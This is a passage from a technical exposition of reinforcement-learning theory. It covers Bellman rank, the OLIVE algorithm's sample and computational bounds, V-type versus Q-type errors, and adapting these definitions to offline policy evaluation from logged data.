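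The random action is there because the candidates disagree about what to do at step $h$. In the 2016 definition, each candidate's own greedy policy chooses that action, so a separate test of every candidate could take $N$ batches. A uniformly random action matches the choice of any given candidate in one episode out of $K$ on average. OLIVE keeps the matching episodes and multiplies their errors by $K$:

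$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f,\pi_t,h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\,\mathbf{1}\big[a_h^{(i)} = \pi_f(s_h^{(i)})\big]\Big(f(s_h^{(i)},a_h^{(i)}) - r_h^{(i)} - f\big(s_{h+1}^{(i)},\pi_f(s_{h+1}^{(i)})\big)\Big).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise. The mean of this estimate is $\mathcal{E}(f,\pi_t,h)$, so one batch is enough to test all the survivors.

In the earlier example with a left and a right state, the candidates are $f^\star = (0.8, 0.5)$, $f_a = (0.9, 0.5)$ and $f_b = (0.8, 0.7)$. OLIVE starts with $f_a$, which predicts 0.9. The greedy policy of $f_a$ goes left and earns 0.8 on average, so the prediction is 0.1 too high, and the whole error is at step 2. Data from the left state eliminates $f_a$, while $f^\star$ and $f_b$ survive because they correctly predict 0.8 there. In the second round OLIVE picks either of them, goes left, earns the predicted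 0.8 and stops. Its output is optimal, even though $f_b$ has not been eliminated and overestimates the value of the right state.

Adding the fourth candidate, $f_c = (0.8, 0.9)$, gives a longer run. It ties with $f_a$ for the highest prediction. If OLIVE breaks the tie in favor of $f_c$, the rounds are:

| Round | Chosen function | Predicted value | Average reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
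| 1 | $f_c$ (goes right) | 0.9 | 0.5 | eliminates $f_b$ and $f_c$ |
| 2 | $f_a$ (goes left) | 0.9 | 0.8 | eliminates $f_a$ |
| 3 | $f^\star$ (goes left) | 0.8 | 0.8 | stops |

Two tests fail, both at step 2, and the Bellman rank with four candidates is 2.

### Why only a few tests can fail

Suppose that OLIVE knows every average exactly and eliminates any function with a nonzero error. Take all the failed rounds in which it collected data at one particular step $h$, and call the functions it chose in those rounds $f_1, f_2, \dots$ in order. When OLIVE chose $f_j$, that function had survived the earlier eliminations at step $h$, so its error under each of the earlier roll-in policies was zero. But its error under its own policy was not. In terms of the embeddings,

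$$\langle \nu_h(f_i), \xi_h(f_j)\rangle = 0 \ \text{ for all } i<j, \qquad \langle \nu_h(f_j), \xi_h(f_j)\rangle \neq 0.$$

If $\nu_h(f_j)$ were a weighted sum of the earlier policy embeddings, the second inner product would be a weighted sum of zeros. So $\nu_h(f_j)$ must be linearly independent of them. At most $d$ vectors in a $d$-dimensional space can be linearly independent, so at most $d$ tests can fail at step $h$, and at most $dH$ in total. With rank 5 and ten steps, OLIVE stops after at most 50 failures, even if it starts with a billion candidates.

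This count holds whichever surviving function OLIVE chooses. Choosing the most optimistic one ensures that OLIVE stops with a good policy. A valid function's errors are all zero, so it predicts exactly what its policy earns, and OLIVE never eliminates it. The chosen function $f_t$ therefore predicts at least as much as the best valid function's policy earns. If $\pi_t$ earns what $f_t$ predicts, it does at least as well as that policy, and OLIVE can stop.

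Without optimism, a learner might gain little from finding that a prediction is correct. A process with ten states and two actions has 1,024 policies that ignore the time step. For each policy, the class could contain a function that correctly predicts what the policy earns and gives lower values to the actions it doesn't choose. All 1,024 functions are valid, so no amount of data would eliminate any of them. A learner that picked among them at random might run hundreds of policies, find every prediction correct, and still not have tried the best one. Jiang and colleagues warn that the number of such functions can make the search exponentially long.

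### Making the argument robust to noise

Linear independence is not robust enough for real data, because nearly identical embeddings can be independent and OLIVE has to tolerate small errors. If each estimate is within $\phi$ of the truth, a surviving candidate's true error under any earlier roll-in policy is at most $2\phi$, but not necessarily zero.

The proof therefore measures volume instead of counting dimensions. For a fixed step $h$, the function embeddings of all the candidates lie in a ball in $d$-dimensional space. Each failed test at step $h$ with policy embedding $p$ restricts the survivors to the slab

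$$\{\xi : |\langle p,\xi\rangle| \le 2\phi\},$$

the region between two parallel planes. The function that failed the test was inside the remaining region until then, but far outside the new slab. OLIVE's settings ensure that its error is at least $6\sqrt d\,\phi$, which is $3\sqrt d$ times the largest error a survivor may have.

The proof tracks the volume of the remaining region by enclosing it in the smallest possible ellipsoid. Cutting an ellipsoid with a slab doesn't always reduce this volume, because the smallest ellipsoid around the slice may be wider in the other directions. Michael Todd showed in 1982 that the new ellipsoid is smaller only if the slab is narrower than the old ellipsoid by a factor of more than $\sqrt d$. With a factor of $3\sqrt d$, the cut reduces the volume to a third, and the widening increases it by a factor of at most $e^{4/9}\approx 1.56$. The new volume is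 therefore at most about 0.52 of the old, which Jiang and colleagues round up to 0.6.

The volume cannot shrink forever. A function embedding that is short enough has an error below $2\phi$ under every policy, so no test can remove the small ball around the origin that contains such vectors. Comparing the first ball with the last one limits the number of failed tests at step $h$ to

$$d\,\frac{\log(\zeta/2\phi)}{\log(5/3)}.$$

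This is the noiseless bound, $d$, multiplied by a logarithm, and the norm parameter $\zeta$ matters much only here. For example, with $d = 10$, $H = 10$, $\zeta = 2\sqrt{10}$ and a target accuracy of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 183 failures per step instead of 10.

A newer proof, which Jamieson teaches, gets a similar result with a determinant. The learner keeps a candidate as long as the sum of its squared estimated errors over all past rounds stays within a budget. For each step $h$, the proof uses the matrix $\Lambda = \lambda I + \sum_i \nu_h(f_i)\nu_h(f_i)^\top$, where $\lambda$ is a small positive number and the sum runs over past roll-in policies. A new policy with embedding $\nu$ multiplies the determinant of $\Lambda$ by $1+\nu^\top\Lambda^{-1}\nu$, which is large only if $\nu$ points in a direction that earlier policies hardly covered. The determinant cannot keep growing that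 fast, so within about $dH$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, there must be one in which the new policy's embedding points mostly in covered directions at every step. The function chosen in that round has small errors in those directions, so its error under its own policy is also small.

### The number of episodes

Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, OLIVE returns a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best valid function's policy after at most

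$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2H^3K}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{N}{\delta}\right)$$

episodes. The tilde hides further logarithms, including that of $\zeta$. If the class contains $Q^\star$, the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal.

The bound is roughly the number of failed tests times the number of episodes that each one requires. The number of failed tests contributes $dH$. After each failure, OLIVE has to estimate the errors of all survivors to within $\phi$, which takes about $K\log(N/\delta)/\phi^2$ episodes. The required precision is

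$$\phi = \frac{\varepsilon}{12H\sqrt d},$$

so $1/\phi^2$ contributes another factor of $dH^2/\varepsilon^2$.

$\phi$ contains $\varepsilon/H$ because an overestimate of about $\varepsilon$ may be spread over $H$ steps, so OLIVE has to detect an error of about $\varepsilon/H$ at a single step. It contains $\sqrt d$ because the ellipsoids shrink only if the error of the failed function is larger than what OLIVE tolerates by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. The logarithm of $N$ appears because all $N$ estimates have to be accurate at once.

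The factor $K$ comes from choosing the action at step $h$ at random. Only one episode in $K$ counts for a given candidate, and its error has weight $K$, so the squared weighted error has a mean of up to $4K$. If the roll-in policy chose this action instead, as in the Q-Bellman rank, the factor would disappear. For that case, Jamieson gives a bound of order $d^2H^6\log N/\varepsilon^2$ with rewards of up to 1 per step. When the total reward is at most 1, as in the 2016 paper, the bound becomes $d^2H^4\log N/\varepsilon^2$.

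The constants are enormous. With the values above, four actions, a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, the proof's settings allow for about 90 trillion episodes. The result is important because doubling the horizon multiplies this number by only about eight, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas the number of episodes required for the worst-case tree grows exponentially with the horizon.

It is unclear how much of OLIVE's bound is necessary. Jiang and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $dHK/\varepsilon^2$, using a process that sends the agent to one of about $dH$ states, each with its own independent choice among $K$ actions. The agent must solve most of these problems separately to do well. OLIVE's bound is larger by a factor of $dH^2\log N$, but in a contextual bandit, where $d$ and $H$ are both 1, it matches the best possible rate of $K\log N/\varepsilon^2$.

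### Unknown rank, approximate rank and infinite classes

OLIVE's settings depend on $d$, which a learner would rarely know. Jiang and colleagues run it with guesses of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and abandon a run once it has taken more rounds than the guess allows. A guess that is too low may keep OLIVE from finishing, but it cannot make OLIVE eliminate a valid function, because the threshold still matches the number of samples, so any policy OLIVE returns is good. The last guess is at most twice the true rank, so the order of the bound doesn't change.

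A weaker guarantee holds when the assumptions are slightly violated. Suppose the best available function has errors of up to $\theta$ instead of zero, and the inner products match the true errors only to within $\eta$. A modified version of OLIVE then loses at most an additional $8H\sqrt d\,(\theta+\eta)$, and collecting more data does not reduce this bound. With $d = H = 10$, a combined violation of 0.001 allows an additional loss of about 0.25, a quarter of the maximum total reward of 1 per episode.

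For infinite classes, the bound replaces $\log N$ with measures of how flexible the policies and value functions are. These are similar to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. The proof then gives $K^2$ instead of $K$, though a sharper analysis might remove the difference.

### The computational problem

OLIVE's running time grows with the number of candidates $N$, while its sample bound depends on $\log N$. A network with a million weights that can each take just two values gives $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ candidates. The logarithm of this number is about 693,000, which is manageable in a sample bound, but no computer could check every candidate.

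In *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018) asked whether a cleverer search could avoid this. They assumed the learner has three oracles, which are fast solvers for standard optimization problems. These fit value functions by least squares, solve linear programs over value functions, and find the policy with the lowest total cost on a list of examples. They proved that OLIVE cannot run with polynomially many calls to these oracles unless P = NP, which would mean that a large family of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable has fast solutions.

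The proof shows that choosing the most optimistic survivor is NP-hard even in tabular processes, where all three oracles are fast. It encodes a logical formula as a process. The formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true. Each variable has two final states, one for "true" and one for "false", and OLIVE's earlier tests have established only that the values of the two states add up to 1. Each clause has a state with seven actions, one for each way to satisfy the clause. Each action leads at random to one of the final states for the three truth values it assumes. A survivor can predict the maximum reward of 1 for every clause only if its values for the final states form a consistent assignment that satisfies the formula. Finding the most optimistic survivor therefore determines whether the formula can be satisfied.

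Older algorithms can still learn tabular processes efficiently by estimating each state separately and planning with dynamic programming. OLIVE's difficulty comes from its constraints, which restrict only averages over several states, so many combinations of individual values satisfy them. Dann and colleagues also attribute part of the difficulty to having to choose a policy and its predicted values together.

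VALOR is a computationally efficient alternative to OLIVE for processes with rich, random observations that each identify a hidden state, where the hidden states change deterministically. The agent can therefore return to a hidden state by repeating the same actions. VALOR explores the possible action sequences depth-first and stops going down a branch when all value functions consistent with its data give the same value for the state there. With $M$ hidden states per step, it needs on the order of $M^3H^8K/\varepsilon^5$ episodes, times the logarithm of the class sizes. This bound is much worse than OLIVE's in $H$ and $\varepsilon$, but VALOR runs in polynomial time given the oracles.

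Later work removed the need for deterministic transitions in some cases. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, study block MDPs, in which each observation again identifies a hidden state but transitions may be random. They show that, under a mild condition, an efficient algorithm for exploring such a process yields one for a regression problem on pairs of observations, and vice versa. If the agent can reset to observations it has already seen, regression on single observations is enough. For low-rank processes, which are more general, they give cryptographic evidence that the corresponding single-observation regression is not enough, even with resets.

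Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Computational Barrier*, nevertheless reduce learning in low-rank processes to supervised learning. Their algorithm avoids solving a full planning problem by repeatedly evaluating and improving a policy inside a learned model, with a bonus for exploration. It needs on the order of $H^5d^3K^2\log|\Theta|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $\Theta$ is a class of transition models that contains the true one. This is compatible with the cryptographic result because they assume a stronger solver. Their solver must find a nearly best member of a given class for any data distribution, while the solver Rohatgi and Foster consider only has to predict well on data that the class fits exactly. The algorithm also requires a correct model of the transitions, whereas OLIVE requires only a valid value function.

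Other efficient methods rely on different structure. Jamieson points to linear processes with known features, where an optimistic choice is easy to compute. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) covers linear classes that satisfy Bellman completeness, but again with deterministic transitions. Huang and colleagues still describe the known algorithms for the general low-Bellman-rank setting as typically intractable.

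### Why greedy policies are enough online

It was not luck that OLIVE found the best policy in the left-right example without correcting $f_b$. When $Q^\star$ is among the survivors, the chosen function predicts at least the optimal value $J(\pi^\star)$. Leaving out sampling error, this gives

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi_t) \;\le\; J_{f_t}(\pi_t) - J(\pi_t) \;=\; \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathcal{E}(f_t,\pi_t,h).$$

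The left side is how much the agent loses by using $\pi_t$ instead of the optimal policy. The right side involves only the states $\pi_t$ reaches. So the agent can confirm that its policy is nearly optimal without visiting the states the optimal policy would reach or knowing which states those are.

An error elsewhere can matter in only two ways. First, $f$ may overestimate a state enough that its greedy policy goes there, in which case running the policy exposes the error, as happened with $f_c$. Second, $f$ may underestimate the best state. Suppose the right state gave a reward of 1 instead of 0.5. The greedy policy for a candidate with the values $(0.8, 0.5)$ would go left and earn exactly the predicted reward, so running it would never expose the error. But OLIVE would try the true function first, because it predicts 1.

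For this reason, the 2016 matrix needs rows only for the candidates' greedy policies. To test a function, OLIVE needs only that function's own greedy policy, which the agent can run. Adding more roll-in policies could raise the rank and rule out functions such as $f_b$ that are good enough.

A fixed dataset takes away this ability to run the relevant policy, and most of the algorithm fails with it:

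- The learner cannot run $\pi_t$ to compare its reward with the prediction, so it has no direct way to decide when to stop.
- It cannot take a random action at step $h$, so the data may lack the action that a candidate prefers.
- A failed test doesn't lead to new data. Online, each wrong function that OLIVE chooses supplies the policy that exposes it, and the proof counts how often this can happen. The logged state distributions stay the same however many functions the learner considers.
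- Optimism becomes dangerous. If every logged episode went left, $f_c$ would survive with its prediction of 0.9 for the right state. An optimistic learner would recommend going right and earn 0.5 instead of 0.8. Many offline methods therefore use pessimism, which means choosing a policy by its worst plausible value.

Eliminating functions with large errors still keeps $Q^\star$, but it can remove other valid functions. It would remove $f_b$ if the logged episodes went right, even if $f_b$ were the only valid candidate.

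The 2016 definition of Bellman rank also gives an embedding $\nu_h(f')$ only to the greedy policies of functions in the class. A doctor's past decisions may not match any of these policies, in which case the distribution of the logged data has no row in the matrix and no embedding. We then cannot use a low Bellman rank to relate errors on the logged data to errors under the target policy.

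## Definitions that replace greedy policies with arbitrary ones

The matrix of Bellman errors can include a row for a doctor's past decisions only if the definition allows roll-in policies that are not greedy for any candidate value function. Such a definition must also specify which policy picks the action at the tested step and which Bellman update the candidate has to match. Researchers worked out these details gradually between 2016 and 2022, mostly while studying exploration.

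### Separate policies and value functions

Jiang and colleagues already took the first step toward arbitrary policies in their 2016 paper. Their definition uses only the greedy policy $\pi_f$ and the value of its action, $g_f(s)=f(s,\pi_f(s))$, so a class of $N$ candidates amounts to a list of $N$ pairs $(\pi_f,g_f)$.

Such pairs don't have to come from functions of states and actions. The learner can instead start with a set $\Pi$ of policies and a set $G$ of functions that assign a value to each state, and combine every policy with every function. The average Bellman error of a pair is then

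$$\mathcal{E}\big((\pi,g),\pi',h\big)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,g(s_h)-r_h-g(s_{h+1})\,\right],$$

where the roll-in policy $\pi'$ chooses the first $h-1$ actions and $\pi$ chooses the action at step $h$. Any policy in $\Pi$ can be the roll-in policy. In the sample bound, $\log N$ becomes $\log|\Pi|+\log|G|$, so a thousand policies and a thousand value functions count as much as a class of a million candidates.

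This extension has two features needed for learning from logged data. A policy can have a row without being greedy for any function, and a pair is correct if $g$ predicts the return of $\pi$, which is the aim of policy evaluation. But the learner must still be able to run the policies in $\Pi$, and the pair's own policy still chooses the tested action.

### The action at the tested step

The V-Bellman rank and the Q-Bellman rank, also called the V-type and the Q-type, differ only in this action. The candidate's greedy policy picks it in the V-type, and the roll-in policy $\pi'$ does in the Q-type:

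$$\mathcal{E}_V(f,\pi',h)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'}_h}\big[(f-\mathcal{T}f)(s,\pi_f(s))\big],\qquad \mathcal{E}_Q(f,\pi',h)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi'}_h}\big[(f-\mathcal{T}f)(s,a)\big].$$

The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explain that the V-type error is so named because it depends on $f$ only through the state values $f(s,\pi_f(s))$, and the Q-type error because it depends on the whole function. The notes also define both versions for every policy in a given class, whether or not the policy is greedy for some candidate $f$.

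The two errors coincide when the roll-in policy is $\pi_f$. The telescoping identity uses only this case, so OLIVE's stopping rule works with either version. Elsewhere in the matrix the difference can be large. *Non-Linear Reinforcement Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2022) gives an example, due to Dann, with a single step and $N$ equally likely contexts. In every context, action 1 earns 0 and action 2 earns 0.5. The candidates are the true function and $N$ wrong functions $f_1, \dots, f_N$. Each $f_i$ is correct except that it predicts action 1 earns 1 in context $i$. Its greedy policy therefore takes action 1 in context $i$ and action 2 everywhere else.

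- In the V-type matrix, $f_j$ picks its own action. It always picks action 1 in context $j$, so its error is $1/N$ under every roll-in policy. All rows are equal, and the rank is 1.
- In the Q-type matrix, the greedy policy of $f_i$ picks the action. It takes action 1 only in context $i$, so it reveals the mistake of $f_i$ and no other. The entries for the wrong candidates are $1/N$ on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so the rank is at least $N$.

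The V-type rank can also exceed the Q-type rank. Suppose the candidates are linear in $m$ known features $\phi(s,a)$ and satisfy Bellman completeness. As in linear processes, the roll-in policy's mean feature vector serves as its embedding, so the Q-type rank is at most $m$. In the V-type error, the candidate picks the action, so this mean also depends on the candidate. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021) point out in *Bellman Eluder Dimension* that the V-type rank can be arbitrarily large in this setting.

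The Q-type definition suits logged data better because estimating a V-type error requires records in which someone took the candidate's preferred action. OLIVE collects such records by taking a uniformly random action at the tested step, but a learner that has only last year's hospital records cannot try new actions. It could instead keep only the records that match the candidate's action and divide by the probability with which the behaviour policy took it. Each matching record gets a weight of 100 if that probability is 1%, and there are no matching records if the hospital's protocol never allowed the action.

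A Q-type error is the unweighted average of $f(s,a)-r-\max_{a'}f(s',a')$ over the logged records. The action $a'$ doesn't have to appear in the log, because the learner only uses the value $f$ assigns to it. Researchers who study online reinforcement learning often prefer the Q-type too, according to *A General Framework for Sample-Efficient Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), because it avoids the factor of $K$ in the sample bound.

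The bandit example shows the drawback of this convenience. If the log contains no example of action 1 in context 7, we cannot detect the mistake of $f_7$ from it. The V-type rank is still 1 because its definition assumes that the agent can try the action. The Q-type rank is high because it accounts for the $N$ different mistakes that a dataset can miss.

### Making the test part of the definition

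*Bilinear Classes* (2021), by Du and colleagues, covers both types with one definition that treats the test itself as a variable. Each candidate $f$ comes with an estimation policy $\pi_{\text{est}}(f)$, which picks the tested action after $\pi_f$ has chosen the earlier ones, and with a discrepancy function $\ell_f(o,g)$, which scores another candidate $g$ on an observed transition $o=(s_h,a_h,r_h,s_{h+1})$. A realizable class is bilinear if there are vectors $X_h(f)$ and $W_h(g)$ such that

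$$\big|\mathcal{E}(f,\pi_f,h)\big|\le\big|\langle W_h(f)-W_h(f^\star),X_h(f)\rangle\big|,$$

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\ell_f(o,g)]\big|=\big|\langle W_h(g)-W_h(f^\star),X_h(f)\rangle\big|,$$

where $f^\star$ is the true candidate. $X_h$ plays the role of the policy embedding and $W_h$ that of the function embedding. The equality lets the learner reuse one batch of data to test every $g$. The inequality guarantees that a candidate cannot pass this test on its own data while badly mispredicting its own policy's reward. Setting $\pi_{\text{est}}(f)=\pi_f$ and using the ordinary Bellman error gives the Q-type. A uniformly random action, with OLIVE's correction for it, gives the V-type.

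A freely chosen discrepancy function brings in processes where the ordinary Bellman error does not split into two vectors. In a linear mixture model, the transition probabilities are $P(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\theta^\star,\phi(s,a,s')\rangle$ for known features and an unknown vector $\theta^\star$, and each candidate is a guess $\theta_g$. Leaving out rewards, the ordinary Bellman error of $g$ is

$$\Big\langle\theta_g-\theta^\star,\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}\Big[\sum_{s'}\phi(s_h,a_h,s')\,V_g(s')\Big]\Big\rangle,$$

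where $V_g(s')$ is the value that $g$ predicts from $s'$ on. The second vector depends on the roll-in policy and also on $g$, so it cannot be a policy embedding. Du and colleagues replace $V_g$ with $V_f$, the values that belong to the roll-in policy's own candidate, and the dependence on $g$ disappears from the second vector. So it matters which function or policy supplies the value of the next state, and the same issue comes up again with logged data.

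The Bellman eluder dimension instead makes the family of test distributions an explicit part of the definition. For a step $h$, let $e_f=f-\mathcal{T}f$ be the Bellman error of $f$ as a function of state and action. Jin and colleagues call a distribution $\rho$ $\varepsilon$-independent of $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_n$ if some candidate $f$ satisfies

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho_i}[e_f]\big)^2}\le\varepsilon\quad\text{but}\quad\big|\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[e_f]\big|>\varepsilon.$$

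In other words, some function has a larger average Bellman error under $\rho$, even though its average errors under the earlier distributions are small. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence from the chosen family in which each distribution is $\varepsilon'$-independent of those before it, with the same $\varepsilon'\ge\varepsilon$ throughout the sequence. If this length differs between steps, the dimension is the largest one.

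Jin and colleagues use two families of distributions, one containing those that the candidates' greedy policies produce and the other containing those concentrated on a single state-action pair. The choice changes the dimension in the earlier example with a left and a right state, where the greedy policies of $f^\star$, $f_a$ and $f_b$ all go left. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, the greedy family covers only the left state at step 2, so the dimension is 1. The family of single pairs also covers the right state, which reveals the error of $f_b$, so the dimension is 2.

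If the Bellman rank is $d$, the dimension for the greedy family is at most a constant times $1+d\log(1+\zeta/\varepsilon)$. OLIVE's guarantee applies only to this family, because it measures averages over a policy's whole distribution. GOLF, a second algorithm from the same paper, works with either family. It keeps the candidates with a small squared error, using Bellman completeness to remove the noise, and runs the greedy policy of the most optimistic one. The Q-type version of GOLF needs on the order of $H^2d\log N/\varepsilon^2$ episodes up to logarithmic factors, where $N$ is the total number of functions in its two classes. This bound is linear in $d$, while OLIVE's is quadratic.

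The V-type and Q-type still differ under this measure. *On the Statistical Efficiency of Reward-Free Exploration in Non-Linear RL* shows that in a contextual bandit with $N$ contexts, the V-type dimension can be of order $\log N$ while the Q-type dimension is of order $N$. Bilinear classes allow errors other than the Bellman error, and the eluder dimension covers some nonlinear classes that are not bilinear, so neither generalization replaces the other. Both were designed for agents that collect their own data, but a family of distributions could also consist of those that behaviour policies produced.

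### The definition for logged data

Zanette and Wainwright (2022), in *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adapted Bellman rank to learning from logged data. They consider a discounted process and aim to estimate the value of a target policy $\pi$ from a dataset generated by $m$ behaviour policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m$. Their definition uses a set of policies and a set of candidate functions. It requires embeddings $\nu$ and $\xi$ with $d$ entries whose inner product equals the average Bellman error for every policy and function in these sets. They explain in a footnote that they dropped the restriction to greedy policies because the dataset may have been generated by other policies.

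The policy set must contain all the behaviour policies and the target. It needn't contain the candidates' greedy policies, because the learner is evaluating a policy chosen in advance. The error is therefore the policy evaluation error, $f-\mathcal{T}^\pi f$, and the roll-in policy picks the tested action, as in the Q-type. With discounting there is one matrix instead of $H$, because each policy's state distribution mixes all time steps. The definition has no norm parameter $\zeta$, because Zanette and Wainwright's error bound does not change when the embeddings are rescaled.

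The condition as printed does not quite match the proof that uses it. The printed formula is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\big[(f-\mathcal{T}^{\pi}f)(s,a)\big]=\langle\nu_\pi,\xi_f\rangle\quad\text{for every }\pi\text{ in the policy set},$$

with the same $\pi$ in both places. For a behaviour policy, this compares $f$ with the behaviour policy's own Bellman update, although the aim is to evaluate the target. Suppose that the first step leads to a state where treating pays 1 and waiting pays 0. The target policy always treats, and the behaviour policy treats half the time. The target's true value function predicts 1 at the start. Under the target's update its error there is $1-1=0$, but under the behaviour policy's update it is $1-0.5=0.5$. The printed formula would count the correct answer as a mistake.

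The printed condition is also too easy to satisfy. By the discounted telescoping identity, its left side equals

$$(1-\gamma)\big(J_f(\pi)-J(\pi)\big).$$

If every episode starts in the same state, $J_f(\pi)$ is the average of the values that $f$ gives the actions in that state, weighted by the policy's action probabilities. A vector with $K+1$ entries can therefore represent each policy, with $K$ entries for its action probabilities in the starting state and one for its value $J(\pi)$. The rank would be at most $K+1$ for every process and every class, including the tree with $K^H$ leaves in which efficient learning is impossible.

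In the proof, Zanette and Wainwright use the target's update under every behaviour policy. The condition they need is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi'}}\big[(f-\mathcal{T}^{\pi}f)(s,a)\big]=\langle\nu_{\pi'},\xi_f\rangle\quad\text{for every }\pi'\in\{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m,\pi\}$$

and every candidate $f$, with the target $\pi$ fixed. The learner can estimate the left side for each behaviour policy from its logged transitions, by averaging $f(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi(s'))$. It knows the target policy, so it can fill in the next action itself. With this condition the proof works as written, and the rest of this discussion uses it.

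The proof only needs the class to contain one function whose average error is zero under the target policy and under each behaviour policy, so the class doesn't have to contain $Q^\pi$. This is a version of the 2016 idea of a valid function. With several target policies, each pair of a target and a function gets its own vector $\xi$, much as in the 2016 extension, while a roll-in policy can often keep the same $\nu$ for all targets. Liu and colleagues also allow arbitrary roll-in policies, but use the update $\mathcal{T}$ because their candidates approximate $Q^\star$.

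### How the rank changes with the policy set

In the left-right example, let the target policy go left and the behaviour policy go right. There is no choice left after the first action, so $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ and $\mathcal{T}f$ agree at step 2, and the matrix for that step is:

| Roll-in policy | Error of $f^\star$ | Error of $f_a$ | Error of $f_b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target policy (goes left) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
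| Behaviour policy (goes right) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

With only greedy policies, every row was $(0,\ 0.1,\ 0)$ and the rank was 1. The behaviour policy adds the row $(0,\ 0,\ 0.2)$, which raises the rank to 2, although the process and the candidates have not changed. Adding more behaviour policies would not raise the rank further. For example, a policy that goes right 30% of the time has the row $(0,\ 0.07,\ 0.06)$, which is a weighted average of the two rows in the table.

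A higher rank means that an online agent may need to run more policies, but a low rank does not guarantee accurate evaluation from a fixed dataset. To evaluate one target policy, the matrix needs only $m+1$ rows, one for the target and one for each behaviour policy. Its rank is therefore at most $m+1$ in any process, and at most 2 with a single behaviour policy. In the table, the behaviour policy's data reveal the harmless error of $f_b$ but not the error of $f_a$, which makes the target policy look better than it is. Accuracy depends on whether the target's row is a combination of the behaviour policies' rows, and on how large the weights are. Zanette and Wainwright's error bound measures this through the embeddings.

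Low rank becomes a real restriction when there are many policies. If 200 clinics each follow their own policy and the rank is 5, the rows of at most five clinics determine the rest. Bounds on the rank from the structure of the process are therefore still useful if they hold for arbitrary policies. The next table gives these bounds for one step of an episode. In policy evaluation, the target policy replaces the candidate's greedy policy, so it picks the tested action in the V-type.

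| Process | V-type bound | Q-type bound |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ states and $K$ actions | $S$ | $SK$ |
| Low-rank transitions with $m$ factors, any candidates | $m$ | none that depends only on $m$ |
| Same, with rewards and candidates linear in the $m$ features | $m$ | $m$ |
| Linear-quadratic control, $n$ state and $k$ action coordinates | $n^2+1$ | $(n+k)^2+1$ |
| $Z$ hidden states and $O$ observations, memoryless candidates and target | $Z$ | $ZOK$ |

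The tabular bound does not change when the policy set grows, because its proof never assumes that the roll-in policy is greedy. The policy embedding is a list of state or state-action probabilities, which exists for every policy. The bound holds even if the doctors act at random or remember earlier visits, because once the state and action are known, the expected error does not depend on how the patient got there.

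The low-rank bound still holds for the same reason. Its policy embedding is the mean of the features $\phi(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})$ at the previous step, which exists for any policy. With discounting, the V-type bound becomes $m+1$ because the starting distribution requires its own entry. Adding policies can raise the actual rank towards these limits, as the behaviour policy did in the left-right example, but never beyond them.

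Switching to the Q-type can raise the rank above the number of factors. The bandit with $N$ contexts is a low-rank process with one factor, because the distribution of contexts never changes, but its Q-type rank is at least $N$. The rank is higher because the roll-in policy can pick a different action in each context, and the factor contains no information about those choices. If rewards and candidates are linear in the features, the mean of $\phi(s_h,a_h)$ is enough to describe the tested actions, and the bound is $m$ again. Otherwise the learner can return to the V-type by giving each record the weight $\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_b(a\mid s)$, but only if it knows the behaviour policy's action probabilities and they are positive wherever the target's are.

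### Partially observed processes

The V-type bound of $Z$ also holds after the enlargement, even if the behaviour policy chooses the actions before step $h$ using the whole history or things the doctor noticed but never wrote down. Those actions still affect the test only through the probabilities of the $Z$ hidden states. Only the candidates and the target policy have to be memoryless.

In the Q-type, the test also depends on how the behaviour policy responds to the current observation. The policy embedding then needs an entry for each combination of hidden state, observation and action, so the bound on the rank becomes $ZOK$. This is 800 with 10 hidden states, 20 observations and 4 actions, but the bound is too large to be useful if the observations are camera images. The bandit shows that the rank itself can grow with the number of observations, because the bandit is also a partially observed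 process with one hidden state and $N$ observations. Jin and colleagues likewise give partially observed processes with memoryless candidates as a natural case of low V-type and high Q-type rank.

Suppose instead that the tested actions in the log came from a randomized trial, which assigned them without using the current observation. Each behaviour policy's row then depends on the policy only through the probabilities of hidden states and actions, so these rows span at most $ZK$ dimensions. The target policy, which responds to observations, adds at most one more.

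Even when the bound on the rank still holds, the class may no longer contain a suitable function. Suppose that a fever can come from two illnesses, and that treatment earns a reward of 1 for the first and 0 for the second. Half of the patients with a fever have the first illness if earlier decisions followed the target policy, and nine in ten do if they followed the behaviour policy. The average reward for treating a fever is therefore 0.5 under the target policy and 0.9 under the behaviour policy. A memoryless function has to make the same prediction in both cases, so none has zero average error under both policies, even though the V-type rank is at most 2.

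The conflict disappears if each observation determines the hidden state, as in block MDPs. The value of a memoryless target policy then depends only on the current observation and action, so its true value function has zero error under every behaviour policy.

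## Evaluating a policy from logged data when Bellman rank is low

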